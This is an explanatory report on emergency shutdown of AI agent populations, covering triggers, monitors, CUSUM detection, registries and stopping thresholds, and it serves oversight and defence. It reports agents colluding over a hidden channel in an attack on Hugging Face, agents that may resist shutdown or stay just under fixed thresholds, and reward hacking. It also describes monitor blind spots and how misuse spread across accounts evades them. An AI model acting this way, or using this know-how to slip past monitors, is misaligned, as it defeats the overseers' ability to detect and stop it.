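# Emergency shutdown of populations of autonomous AI agents: who can trigger it, on what evidence, and how it is carried out

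## What an emergency reduction of running agents involves

An emergency reduction is a forced cut, partial or total, in the number of running AI agents. An agent is an AI model and the program that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending payments, with little human involvement. The operator is the company or person that runs the agents and holds their accounts and permissions. An agent population is all the agents running at a given time under one operator, on one platform or in one network. The trigger is the event or decision that starts a reduction. It can come from the operator, a public authority or a validator, which is a party or process separate from the operator that checks what agents do and can raise an alert.

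The matter became urgent in 2026. In June, a US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users. A month later, agents that its competitor OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face stopped them with its own defences. The law professor Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that neither stop rested on a body of law made for AI. In September, Scribner reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that companies were still experimenting with ways to detect a rogue agent and cut off what it runs on.

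### From one agent to a population

A language model by itself produces only text. If someone asks it to send an email, the model outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez emphasizes this division because it is where an agent can be stopped. The program is conventional software, so it can be disabled, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential (a password or digital key that lets an agent use an account or service), closing an account or cutting a connection. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the program as running a loop. The model plans a step, the program carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model plans again. They call a system an agent only if it has this loop.

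The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, defines agentic AI systems as composed of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret their situation. An agent that starts and directs others is an orchestrator, and the ones it starts are sub-agents. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the surrounding code limits the orchestrator to starting a total of 16 sub-agents per question. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that starts as many agents as the model's plan needs, such as three for a plan with three tool calls, but runs at most eight at once. One type of agent can draw up a further plan for part of the job and hand it back to the orchestrator, which then starts more agents. Every half second, a clean-up routine ends any agent that has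 exceeded its time limit, which is never longer than 60 seconds.

These are small numbers. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The exception was coding tools, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

Stopping a population of agents is harder than switching off one machine because the population can grow while staff are still looking for it. If 1,000 agents are running, their orchestrators start 50 new ones a minute (the spawn rate), and staff can end 40 a minute, then 1,100 will be running after ten minutes. If staff block new starts first, they can end all 1,000 in 25 minutes at the same rate. Where every agent can start others, the spawn rate rises with the population, so each minute of delay adds more agents than the one before.

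The parts of a population also run on equipment that belongs to different firms. One company may develop the model, another deploy the agent and a third supply the servers, and according to Perez, each can stop only its part of the system. Scribner writes that a company can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. How many agents one organisation can stop depends on where they work. Inside a single company, the operator controls every agent and can stop them all. On a platform that several companies share, each controls only its own agents and relies on agreed rules for the rest. The open internet has no common authority, and Reid and colleagues conclude that when a failure spreads there through shared services, such as marketplaces or identity providers, no operator can halt it alone.

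A clean stop also has to close every scheduled task and delivered instruction that a halted system leaves behind. If an operator shuts down an orchestrator and the signal doesn't reach its sub-agents, they can keep running unsupervised. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* proposed that the original user should be able to shut down every sub-agent gracefully. Reid and colleagues list the same remedy as recursive shutdown, and add a time limit on how long each agent can run, so that an agent that misses the signal still stops.

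### Degrees of reduction

Several measures fall short of ending everything, and operators can combine them.

| Measure | Agents already running | New agents | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Continue, more slowly | May still start | Continues, more slowly |
| Pause | Halt and can resume | Need a separate block | Waits |
| Population cap | Continue, up to a set number | Cannot start above that number | Continues |
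| Partial cut | Some halt or end, the rest continue | Usually need a block too | Passes to the remaining agents or lapses |
| Full shutdown | All end | None start | Someone must finish, cancel or undo it |

Unlike the other measures, a population cap can be in force before any alarm. The limit of eight in *AnovaX* is such a cap, while the limit of 16 in *ArcticSwarm* applies to every sub-agent ever started for a question, so it also bounds the total. Lowering a cap in an emergency does not end any agents already running. If 1,000 agents are running and an operator lowers the cap from 1,000 to 400, the operator must also choose 600 to end or wait for that many to finish.

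The breadth of a shutdown measure matters as much as its severity. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) contrast cutting power to one chip with cutting it to an entire data centre to illustrate that broader measures may do more collateral damage. They suggest that whoever issues an order should ask which measure, or combination of measures, would halt the incident with the least disruption. In the first minutes, that person may not know enough to answer. For example, an operator who cannot tell which 50 of 1,000 agents are at fault can only stop too many or wait.

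### The six steps

Every design has to provide for six steps: sense the danger, decide whether it warrants a reduction, order the reduction, carry it out, confirm that it worked, and restart. A failure at one step can undo good work at the others. Perez describes a failure at the second step, at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. High-pressure alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

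Suppose an online shop runs 1,000 customer-service agents in 40 teams, each with one orchestrator and 24 sub-agents. Twenty-four of the teams, 600 agents in all, can pay refunds; the others only answer questions. Refunds normally run at 30 a minute. At 14:00 they jump to 300, and at 14:02 a monitor raises the alarm because they have exceeded 150 a minute for two minutes (sense). The engineer on duty checks a sample, finds refunds for orders that never existed, and at 14:06 decides on a partial cut (decide). She instructs the platform to block new agents, revoke the refund credential and pause the 24 refund teams, which leaves 400 agents running (order). The platform does this at 14:07 (carry out), by which time the agents have issued about 2,100 refunds instead of the usual 210. She then counts the agents still running and finds that one orchestrator crashed before passing on the pause, so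 its 24 sub-agents are still promising customers refunds they can no longer pay. Another 400 refunds are queued at the payment company, which will send them at 15:00 unless someone there cancels them (confirm). She ends the 24 agents directly and calls the payment company. Two days later, after the fault has been found and repaired, one team of 25 returns under a cap, and the rest follow after a day of normal refunds (restart).

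The confirm step can be rehearsed. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an employee has a test agent make several harmless simulated changes. The employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, while a message to a supplier is pending and an account update is queued. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. A green dashboard is not enough, because in the invented shop it would have shown a successful pause while 24 agents were still exchanging messages.

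Aviation offers a model for restarting agents after a shutdown. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had determined their cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the ban in November 2020 only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before its next flight.

### Escalator, chemical plant, railway

Lawmakers and engineers have faced these choices with other machines, and Perez uses their solutions as a benchmark for AI. He asks four questions about any stop. What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side damage? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies a stop? Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

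It is easy to say who can stop an escalator, on what evidence and how. Anyone present may press the stop button, and recognising the danger takes no training. Even so, in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, which was marked, and he died ten days later. In July, after a publicity campaign, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

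A chemical plant is different because a sudden halt can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If someone just cuts the power or shuts a valve, the material stays hot and keeps reacting, which can cause a runaway reaction, a burst of pressure or a cloud of toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, following written procedures. An automatic system of sensors, logic and shutdown valves backs them up by taking the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. Authority over shutdowns rests mostly with people who have the relevant expertise. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator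 in charge of the unit order one.

Stopping an agent can leave its work half finished. OpenAI gave the example of an agent that is stopped after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting. It proposed that the agent prepare a fallback before acting, such as a script that would warn the two invitees. OpenAI acknowledged that such fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that a fallback might itself need an agent to run it. It also said that shutting down even a malfunctioning agent could do more harm than good if the agent was helping in a life-threatening emergency.

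Stopping a machine can also create danger when something else depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut off the engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, and it rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. Shutting down an agent that screens payments for fraud poses a similar problem, because without a replacement, payments either stop or go through unchecked.

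A stopped train affects every other train on the line. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile to lay detonators, small charges that went off under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. OpenAI adopted a comparable default in 2026. According to Scribner, its responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

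Passengers can raise an alarm but don't control the brakes. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations goes to the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Leaving the decision to the driver is usually safer, but it depends on someone answering the alarm. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

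Agentic AI comes out worst on all four of Perez's questions. An operator can stop a running agent at a halt site, such as a server or an account, but the activity may continue at another site. Authority is spread across the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator. The firm that runs the system largely judges the evidence itself, and the law has no means of combining what the developer, the deployer and the user each know. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, a capable agent may also resist being stopped, so Perez wants stops to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter. The older rules also had the advantage that each developed around a single technology in a single field.

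Agents can also obey too readily. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges at the request of a stranger who had impersonated its owner just by changing his display name. Anyone can be allowed to press an escalator's stop button because a needless stop usually does little harm and the person pressing it is physically present. A stop order to a fleet of agents arrives as a message, possibly from far away, so the system has to verify the sender without using up the minutes the order was meant to save.

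## Signals of danger and automated anomaly detection

Detecting a danger starts with something a monitor can count. In the invented shop, the monitor could count refunds per minute and compare them with the normal rate. Some other dangers show up in a single agent's log, while others show up only in totals for the whole population.

### Signals from a single agent

The program around the model can log every request the model makes, and a monitor can search the log for unusual behaviour. The monitor can flag an agent that acts outside its task, such as a refund agent that opens the payroll database, or one that has permissions it lacked an hour earlier. It can also flag odd tool use, such as a call to a tool the agent has never needed before or the same call repeated 500 times in a minute. Reid and colleagues recommend checking each handover of work between agents, either with fixed rules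 on format and range or with a second model that flags implausible content.

A monitor that checks each step separately can miss a danger that builds up over several steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs to a working file and sends the result through an outside email service. Each step is ordinary for the task, but the email includes raw customer data, so the company has leaked it. The paper's monitor therefore keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The data and tool levels can only go up, so an agent that has read a password stays in the highest data category even if its next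 ten steps are harmless.

### Signals from a population

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest list of danger signals measured across many agents. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any task people routinely do.) It proposes automatic circuit breakers for hypothetical markets in which agents buy services from one another. These would slow or halt activity when certain measurements jump, including the frequency of transactions between agents, the share of resources that one group holds, the rate at which agents make new tools, and the rate at which an existing agent starts new ones. An operator would also monitor the number of agents running.

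| Signal | Reading that might raise an alarm | Harmless cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 1,600 instead of 1,000 | A seasonal sale |
| Spawn rate | 150 new agents an hour instead of 100 | An unusually large task |
| Traffic between agents | Messages per minute triple | Two teams start a joint project |
| Share held by one group | A team with 2.5% of the agents uses 30% of the computing power | The team is closing the annual accounts |
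| New tools | Agents write 50 scripts a day instead of five | An update broke the old scripts |

Tomašev and colleagues also propose mapping which agents deal with each other and looking for clusters that are becoming stable and tightly connected. They point out that the map is hard to keep accurate because agents can be deleted and restarted, copied, or represented by proxies.

The paper proposes all this for a large future network of agents. It gives no numbers for its indicators and acknowledges that many of its measures still need to be developed.

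### When no single agent looks dangerous

Suppose each of 1,000 agents starts one helper an hour, and each helper does the same. The population doubles every hour and reaches 8,000 after three hours, even though one new helper an hour is unremarkable for any single agent. To detect this growth, a monitor has to add up the starts across all agents.

Agents can also combine their abilities. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent searches for company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator writes the report. Together they can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group can do, including when the joint product is harmful. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system.

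People can evade monitors that examine one conversation at a time by spreading misuse over many agents and accounts, as *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) shows. The paper's monitor accumulates evidence across accounts, and it found attacks that the researchers had hidden in a large volume of simulated, harmless coding work.

Traffic between agents would have been a useful warning sign in the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, an investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, set up a channel to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. When agents should never exchange messages, a monitor can treat the first message as an anomaly, provided it can see the channel.

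Counting messages can miss an error that spreads through shared files, as a milder case shows. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name in a shared folder. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people told them it didn't exist.

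### The cumulative sum

Spawn rates vary from hour to hour, so a monitor has to distinguish a lasting rise from one busy hour. Statisticians call this change-point detection. As *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the problem, the aim is to notice a shift away from normal with little delay while keeping false alarms under control. A classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. After each reading it updates a running total:

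S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, m is the normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it. When S exceeds a threshold h, the alarm sounds. For example, an operator whose agents normally start 100 new agents an hour (m = 100) might choose k = 10 and h = 60.

| Hour | New agents, x | x − m − k | S | Alarm? |
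|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | −5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 125 | 15 | 15 | No |
| 3 | 140 | 30 | 45 | No |
| 4 | 150 | 40 | 85 | Yes |

A rule that required a single reading above 160 would not have triggered at any point. The cumulative sum responds because the excess persists. If spawning had returned to 100 after the third hour, S would have fallen by 10 an hour and reached zero in the eighth hour.

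The total also helps to estimate when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies the method to the words of a prompt, mentions the standard rule that the change began after the last time S was at zero. In the example, S was last at zero in hour 1, so the engineer would first examine the agents that started in hour 2.

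The allowance k determines which small rises go undetected. At a steady 125 an hour, S grows by 15 each hour and the alarm sounds in the fifth. Although a steady 108 an hour adds 192 more agents a day than usual, it never triggers the alarm. Such slow growth calls for a second monitor on the number of agents running, or for a population cap.

Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The next table uses the same readings and assumes another reading of 150 in the fifth hour. The last column gives the size of a one-hour burst that would set off the alarm from S = 0.

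| h | Alarm sounds | Agents above the normal 100 an hour by then | One-hour burst that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hour 2 | 30 | More than 120 |
| 40 | Hour 3 | 70 | More than 150 |
| 60 | Hour 4 | 120 | More than 170 |
| 100 | Hour 5 | 170 | More than 210 |

With h = 10, the operator learns of the rise two hours sooner than with h = 60, but a single hour with 121 new agents is enough to wake the engineer on duty. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a late alarm does compared with a false one. If orchestrators can start 50 agents a minute, 3,000 can start between hourly readings, so the operator needs readings every minute, with m, k and h adjusted to match.

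*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes the cumulative sum as a trigger for closer oversight and cites a theorem of Lorden and Moustakides. By this theorem, among all rules whose false alarms are on average at least a given time apart, the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case expected delay in detecting a change. This holds only if each reading x enters the sum as log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), the logarithm of how much likelier that reading is after the change than before it. If hourly counts follow a bell curve with constant spread, x − m − k is proportional to this logarithm for a rise of 2k, here from 100 to 120 an hour. For other changes, the simple version still works but is no longer the best possible.

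A harder condition is that someone must know what is normal. The operator can estimate a normal spawn count from past counts, but the text that agents read and write has no simple distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) therefore considers the classical methods impractical for such data. It instead proposes an algorithm that repeatedly places notional bets on how the data have shifted and learns from past readings how to bet. Large winnings are evidence of a change. Even for simple counts, the normal level varies. An office that starts 100 agents at 10 a.m. may start five at midnight, and a new product can permanently double the rate. Once a change proves permanent, the operator has to estimate m again, or the alarm will keep sounding.

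### How well monitors have performed

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 40 simulated tasks in four categories: communication, data handling, system administration and debugging. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet worked through the tasks in 357 runs. From 285 of these runs, they estimated how often an agent moves from one level of risk to another. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even mild risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every risk level. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability of a violation within five steps and raises the alarm when that probability crosses a threshold.

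They then tried it on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation, and compared it with simpler monitors.

| Monitor | Violations flagged | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Language model shown the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
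| *SafetyDrift* | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 ms |

The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 83% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 27%. Whether 3.7 steps is enough warning depends on who has to react. If a step takes ten seconds, a program has plenty of time to block the next action, while a person has an average of 37 seconds to read the alert and decide.

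A bigger reason for caution is that the type of task almost determined whether a violation occurred. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor. The labels are also rough, because they record which tool the agent used and how sensitive its data were. An agent that removed the private details before sending an email still counts as a violator.

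Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives detection rates for a monitor of the company's internal coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial runs containing subtle attacks, all 37 simpler attack runs from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 runs from another outside group. It also caught all five real runs that staff had edited to include harmful actions. This last test is the most realistic but also the smallest. A monitor that misses 40% of attacks would still catch five in a row about one time in 13. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rates for these tests.

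*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites another Anthropic test, in which a monitor of models in training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, cases where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. This figure excludes undiscovered hacks, for which nobody can calculate a detection rate.

A detection rate also covers only the activity the monitor receives. If violations are spread evenly across traffic, a monitor that catches 95% of those it sees but receives only half the traffic catches fewer than half of all violations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, but says developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. It calls for outside evaluators to check whether some traffic is exempt, whether sorting rules send risky activity to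 weaker monitors, and whether records are complete.

Computing demands also limit coverage. If 1,000 agents each take one step a second and a language model needs 588 milliseconds to judge a step, about 590 judgements must be in progress at any moment. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) therefore runs cumulative sums over several streams of readings from an agent, which takes little computation, and uses a language model only when a case needs a closer look. It notes that a rival approach, which reads the model's internal activity, reportedly predicts some failures much earlier than is possible from behaviour. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually lacks the access to the model's internals that this approach requires.

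### Agents that no monitor counts

Many organisations don't know how many agents they have. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 company had approved 300 agents, but a scan of its computers in August 2026 found 18,000. The figure comes from CrowdStrike, which used it to launch the product that did the scan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI to Accountable Agents Why Agent Governance Needs Enforcement*, an article sponsored by the security company RSA, describes a mid-sized bank that believed it had no agents but had more than 4,000. It also cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents running. All three sources have an interest in making the problem look large, but even a tenth of the CrowdStrike figure would be six times what the company had approved.

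An alarm that counts only the 300 approved agents covers 1.7% of the population. The other 17,700 could double in number without changing the count, and a shutdown order sent to the approved list would leave them running.

Agents on private hardware are even harder to count. Anyone can install an open-source agent program on a home computer, and no platform has to register it. If the agent uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model at least receives its requests. If the model runs on the same computer, there may be no outside record until the agent contacts someone else's system. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, while agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. Nobody can monitor the whole population of agents on the open internet, and methods for combining many organisations' partial data are at an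 early stage.

Sometimes an agent's activity is easy to see but its owner is unknown. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-checking agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone. The service's provider can see the traffic but can't tell whose account it comes from, so it has nobody to contact. It can only block the queries and hope they don't return from another address.

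Unknown ownership also makes it hard to measure how much one group controls. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. A monitor that treats every account as independent would count many small users where there may be a few large ones.

### Registries and identities

A registry is a list of agents with facts about each. Goldstuck's *Oracle AI World* describes one that the software company Oracle announced for its business customers. It records each agent's owner, version, permissions and status, and the other components it depends on. An operator can use the list to count agents by owner, compute the spawn rate from new entries and find the person responsible when an alarm sounds. A gap between the list and a scan of the network is a further signal, as in CrowdStrike's example,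 where the gap was 17,700. Oracle's customers can also register agents that run on other companies' platforms, but an Oracle executive acknowledged that control over those agents would differ from control over agents on Oracle's own platform.

An entry on the list is useful only if an agent can prove that the entry is its own. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a cryptographic identifier that it can't forge and linking it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Any agents it creates would also be linked to that owner. An investigator who found one faulty sub-agent could then look up the owner's other agents, which a partial shutdown requires.

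Identity systems designed for people fit agents poorly. The Kantara Initiative, an identity-standards group, says that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, that anyone can copy it at scale, and that no standard process governs how it gets its first credential, according to Biometric Update. Two of the risks Kantara lists directly affect monitoring. An identity can outlive its agent, which inflates the count of agents and leaves a credential for someone else to use. An agent can also acquire new abilities while its permissions and trust rating stay the same, so the registry understates what it can do.

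The technical standards for using digital identities across companies are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues these identities to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Withdrawing an identity, which is important in an emergency, is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks but not agents that run for months.

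Work on common standards continues. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a San Francisco meeting of the group that develops internet standards. She asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. A record tying every agent to a verified person would help stop a runaway population, but it would also document what that person's agents do.

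### Dangers that nobody specified

Even with better counting, someone must anticipate the events that should trigger a kill switch and specify them in advance. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this will often be impossible for agents that work on their own in unfamiliar situations.

Anomaly detection answers part of the objection because it requires a description of normal behaviour, which is easier to supply than a list of dangers. The operator in the worked example specified only a rate of 100 new agents an hour. The alarm would sound in the fourth hour whether the cause was a programming error, a stolen credential, a new kind of misbehaviour or a successful product launch. The method can detect that something has changed, but a person or a second check still has to establish whether the change is dangerous.

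Gardhouse and colleagues are still right about anything the operator didn't think to measure. If the shop's agents began giving customers dangerous advice about electrical repairs, their number, traffic, tools and use of computing power could all stay the same. Measuring more things narrows this gap but produces more false alarms. With 20 independent signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the operator can expect at least one false alarm on 18% of days.

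Fixed triggers can also miss dangers that people foresee. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any static threshold. They recommend measures that change over time and that the agents don't know, as in a financial audit. But secrecy makes disputes harder to settle, because the owner of a halted agent can't check whether it crossed an unpublished threshold. An operator could address this by lodging each threshold with an independent party before it takes effect.

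## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed alarms and their costs

A monitor's alarm is only evidence of danger, so someone has to decide whether that evidence is strong enough to justify stopping the agents. Raising the threshold for a shutdown means that fewer false alarms halt useful work, but more dangerous agents keep running. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who heads an AI security company, complains that nobody has settled who makes this decision, how quickly, or what follows if a false alarm shuts down a critical service.

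### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a population of agents becomes dangerous on one day in 1,000. A detector raises the alarm on 95% of the dangerous days and 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 days, the results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous days | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe days | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All days | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

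Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. The detector rarely raises an alarm on a safe day, but safe days are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one. People can easily mistake the detector's 95% catch rate for the chance that an alarm is real.

The share of real alarms depends on how common danger is (the base rate) and on how often the detector errs on safe days.

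| Danger occurs on | Real alarms if 1% of safe days set off the detector | Real alarms if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Catching more of the dangers would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. If danger came on one day in 1,000 and a detector gave false alarms on 1% of safe days, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct, even if it never missed a danger.

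Test results can mislead when violations are rarer in actual use than in the tests. The *SafetyDrift* monitor was right in 36 of its 40 alarms, but more than half of its test runs contained a violation. If violations occurred in one run in 1,000, the same monitor would be right in about one of every 125 alarms. Nobody has a long record of how often a new kind of agent commits violations, so an operator should repeat the calculation with several plausible rates.

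### The stopping rule

Whether to act on an alarm that is probably false depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability of danger given the alarm. Let C be the harm done by a wrongful stop, including lost work and the effort of restarting. Let H be the harm a rightful stop prevents, minus the harm the stop itself does.

An operator who stops the agents gains H with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Stopping is therefore better on average when

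pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

If H is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The alarm in the example raises the probability of danger to 8.7%, so the operator should stop the agents even though 91% of such alarms are false. Over the 100,000 days, the 999 wrongful stops would cost 999C, while the 95 correct ones would prevent harm worth 9,500C.

Stopping on this alarm is right whenever H is more than about 10.5 times C (999 divided by 95), so the operator doesn't need to know whether the true ratio is 50 or 200. How much of the harm lies ahead does matter, because a stop can't prevent damage that has already happened. An operator who waits for better evidence raises p, but H may shrink in the meantime.

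If H is more than 999 times C, the threshold falls below 0.1%, the probability of danger on an ordinary day, so an operator without a detector shouldn't run such agents at all. With a detector, the probability of danger on a day without an alarm is about one in 20,000, so running them can be worthwhile as long as a stop after an alarm would come in time.

Perez had two language models independently code reports from a public database of AI incidents, and they found no stop of the system involved in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. This doesn't prove that people set their thresholds too high, because the database collects harms and so would rarely include a false alarm or a stop that came early enough to prevent the damage. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez concludes that the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

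### When other people depend on the agents

Suppose stopping the agents would prevent $1 million of net harm when the alarm is right. If stopping them on a false alarm delays an online shop's replies to customers and costs $10,000, the threshold is 1%. If hospitals use the agents to schedule operations, or banks use them to process payments, a mistaken stop might cost $500,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. An alarm that is right 8.7% of the time would therefore justify a full stop for the shop, but not for the hospitals or banks. There, stopping would prevent an average of $87,000 of harm per alarm, at an average cost of $457,000.

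Much of the cost of a wrongful stop falls on people who have no part in the decision. An operator that counted only $50,000 of the $500,000 would use a threshold of about 5% and stop its agents too readily. If it also ignored most of the harm its agents could do to outsiders, it might instead stop them too late.

Businesses that build their work around a model can lose access to it overnight. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of economic harm if authorities use a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, says small firms are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large firms can afford a wider range. Many firms can't easily estimate the cost of a stop because they have never tried one. In a survey of 459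 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

Both executives recommend preparing a fallback. A firm would list the processes that depend on each model and arrange alternatives for the most important ones. A fallback also makes it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence. If it cut the cost of a wrongful stop from $500,000 to $50,000, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 5%, and the 8.7% alarm would be enough to justify a stop.

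The parties to a stop may disagree about every term in the rule. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around their safeguards. As Perez recounts, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that nobody had shown any harm, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The last point concerns H, because a stop prevents little if users can do the same thing elsewhere. The stop also went further than the order, which covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, so everyone lost access.

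### Graduated responses

An operator can choose responses between doing nothing and a full stop. Tomašev and colleagues propose tiers of response for their markets of agents. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular fast-moving agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, also provides for responses that match the severity of an incident.

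The stopping rule can set a threshold for each tier. The next table uses invented figures for agents that process payments.

| Measure | Cost if there is no danger | Net harm prevented if there is | Best choice when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | $0 | $0 | Below 5% |
| Slow the agents and freeze new starts | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% to 21% |
| Pause the suspect teams | $100,000 | $700,000 | 21% to 57% |
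| Stop everything | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Above 57% |

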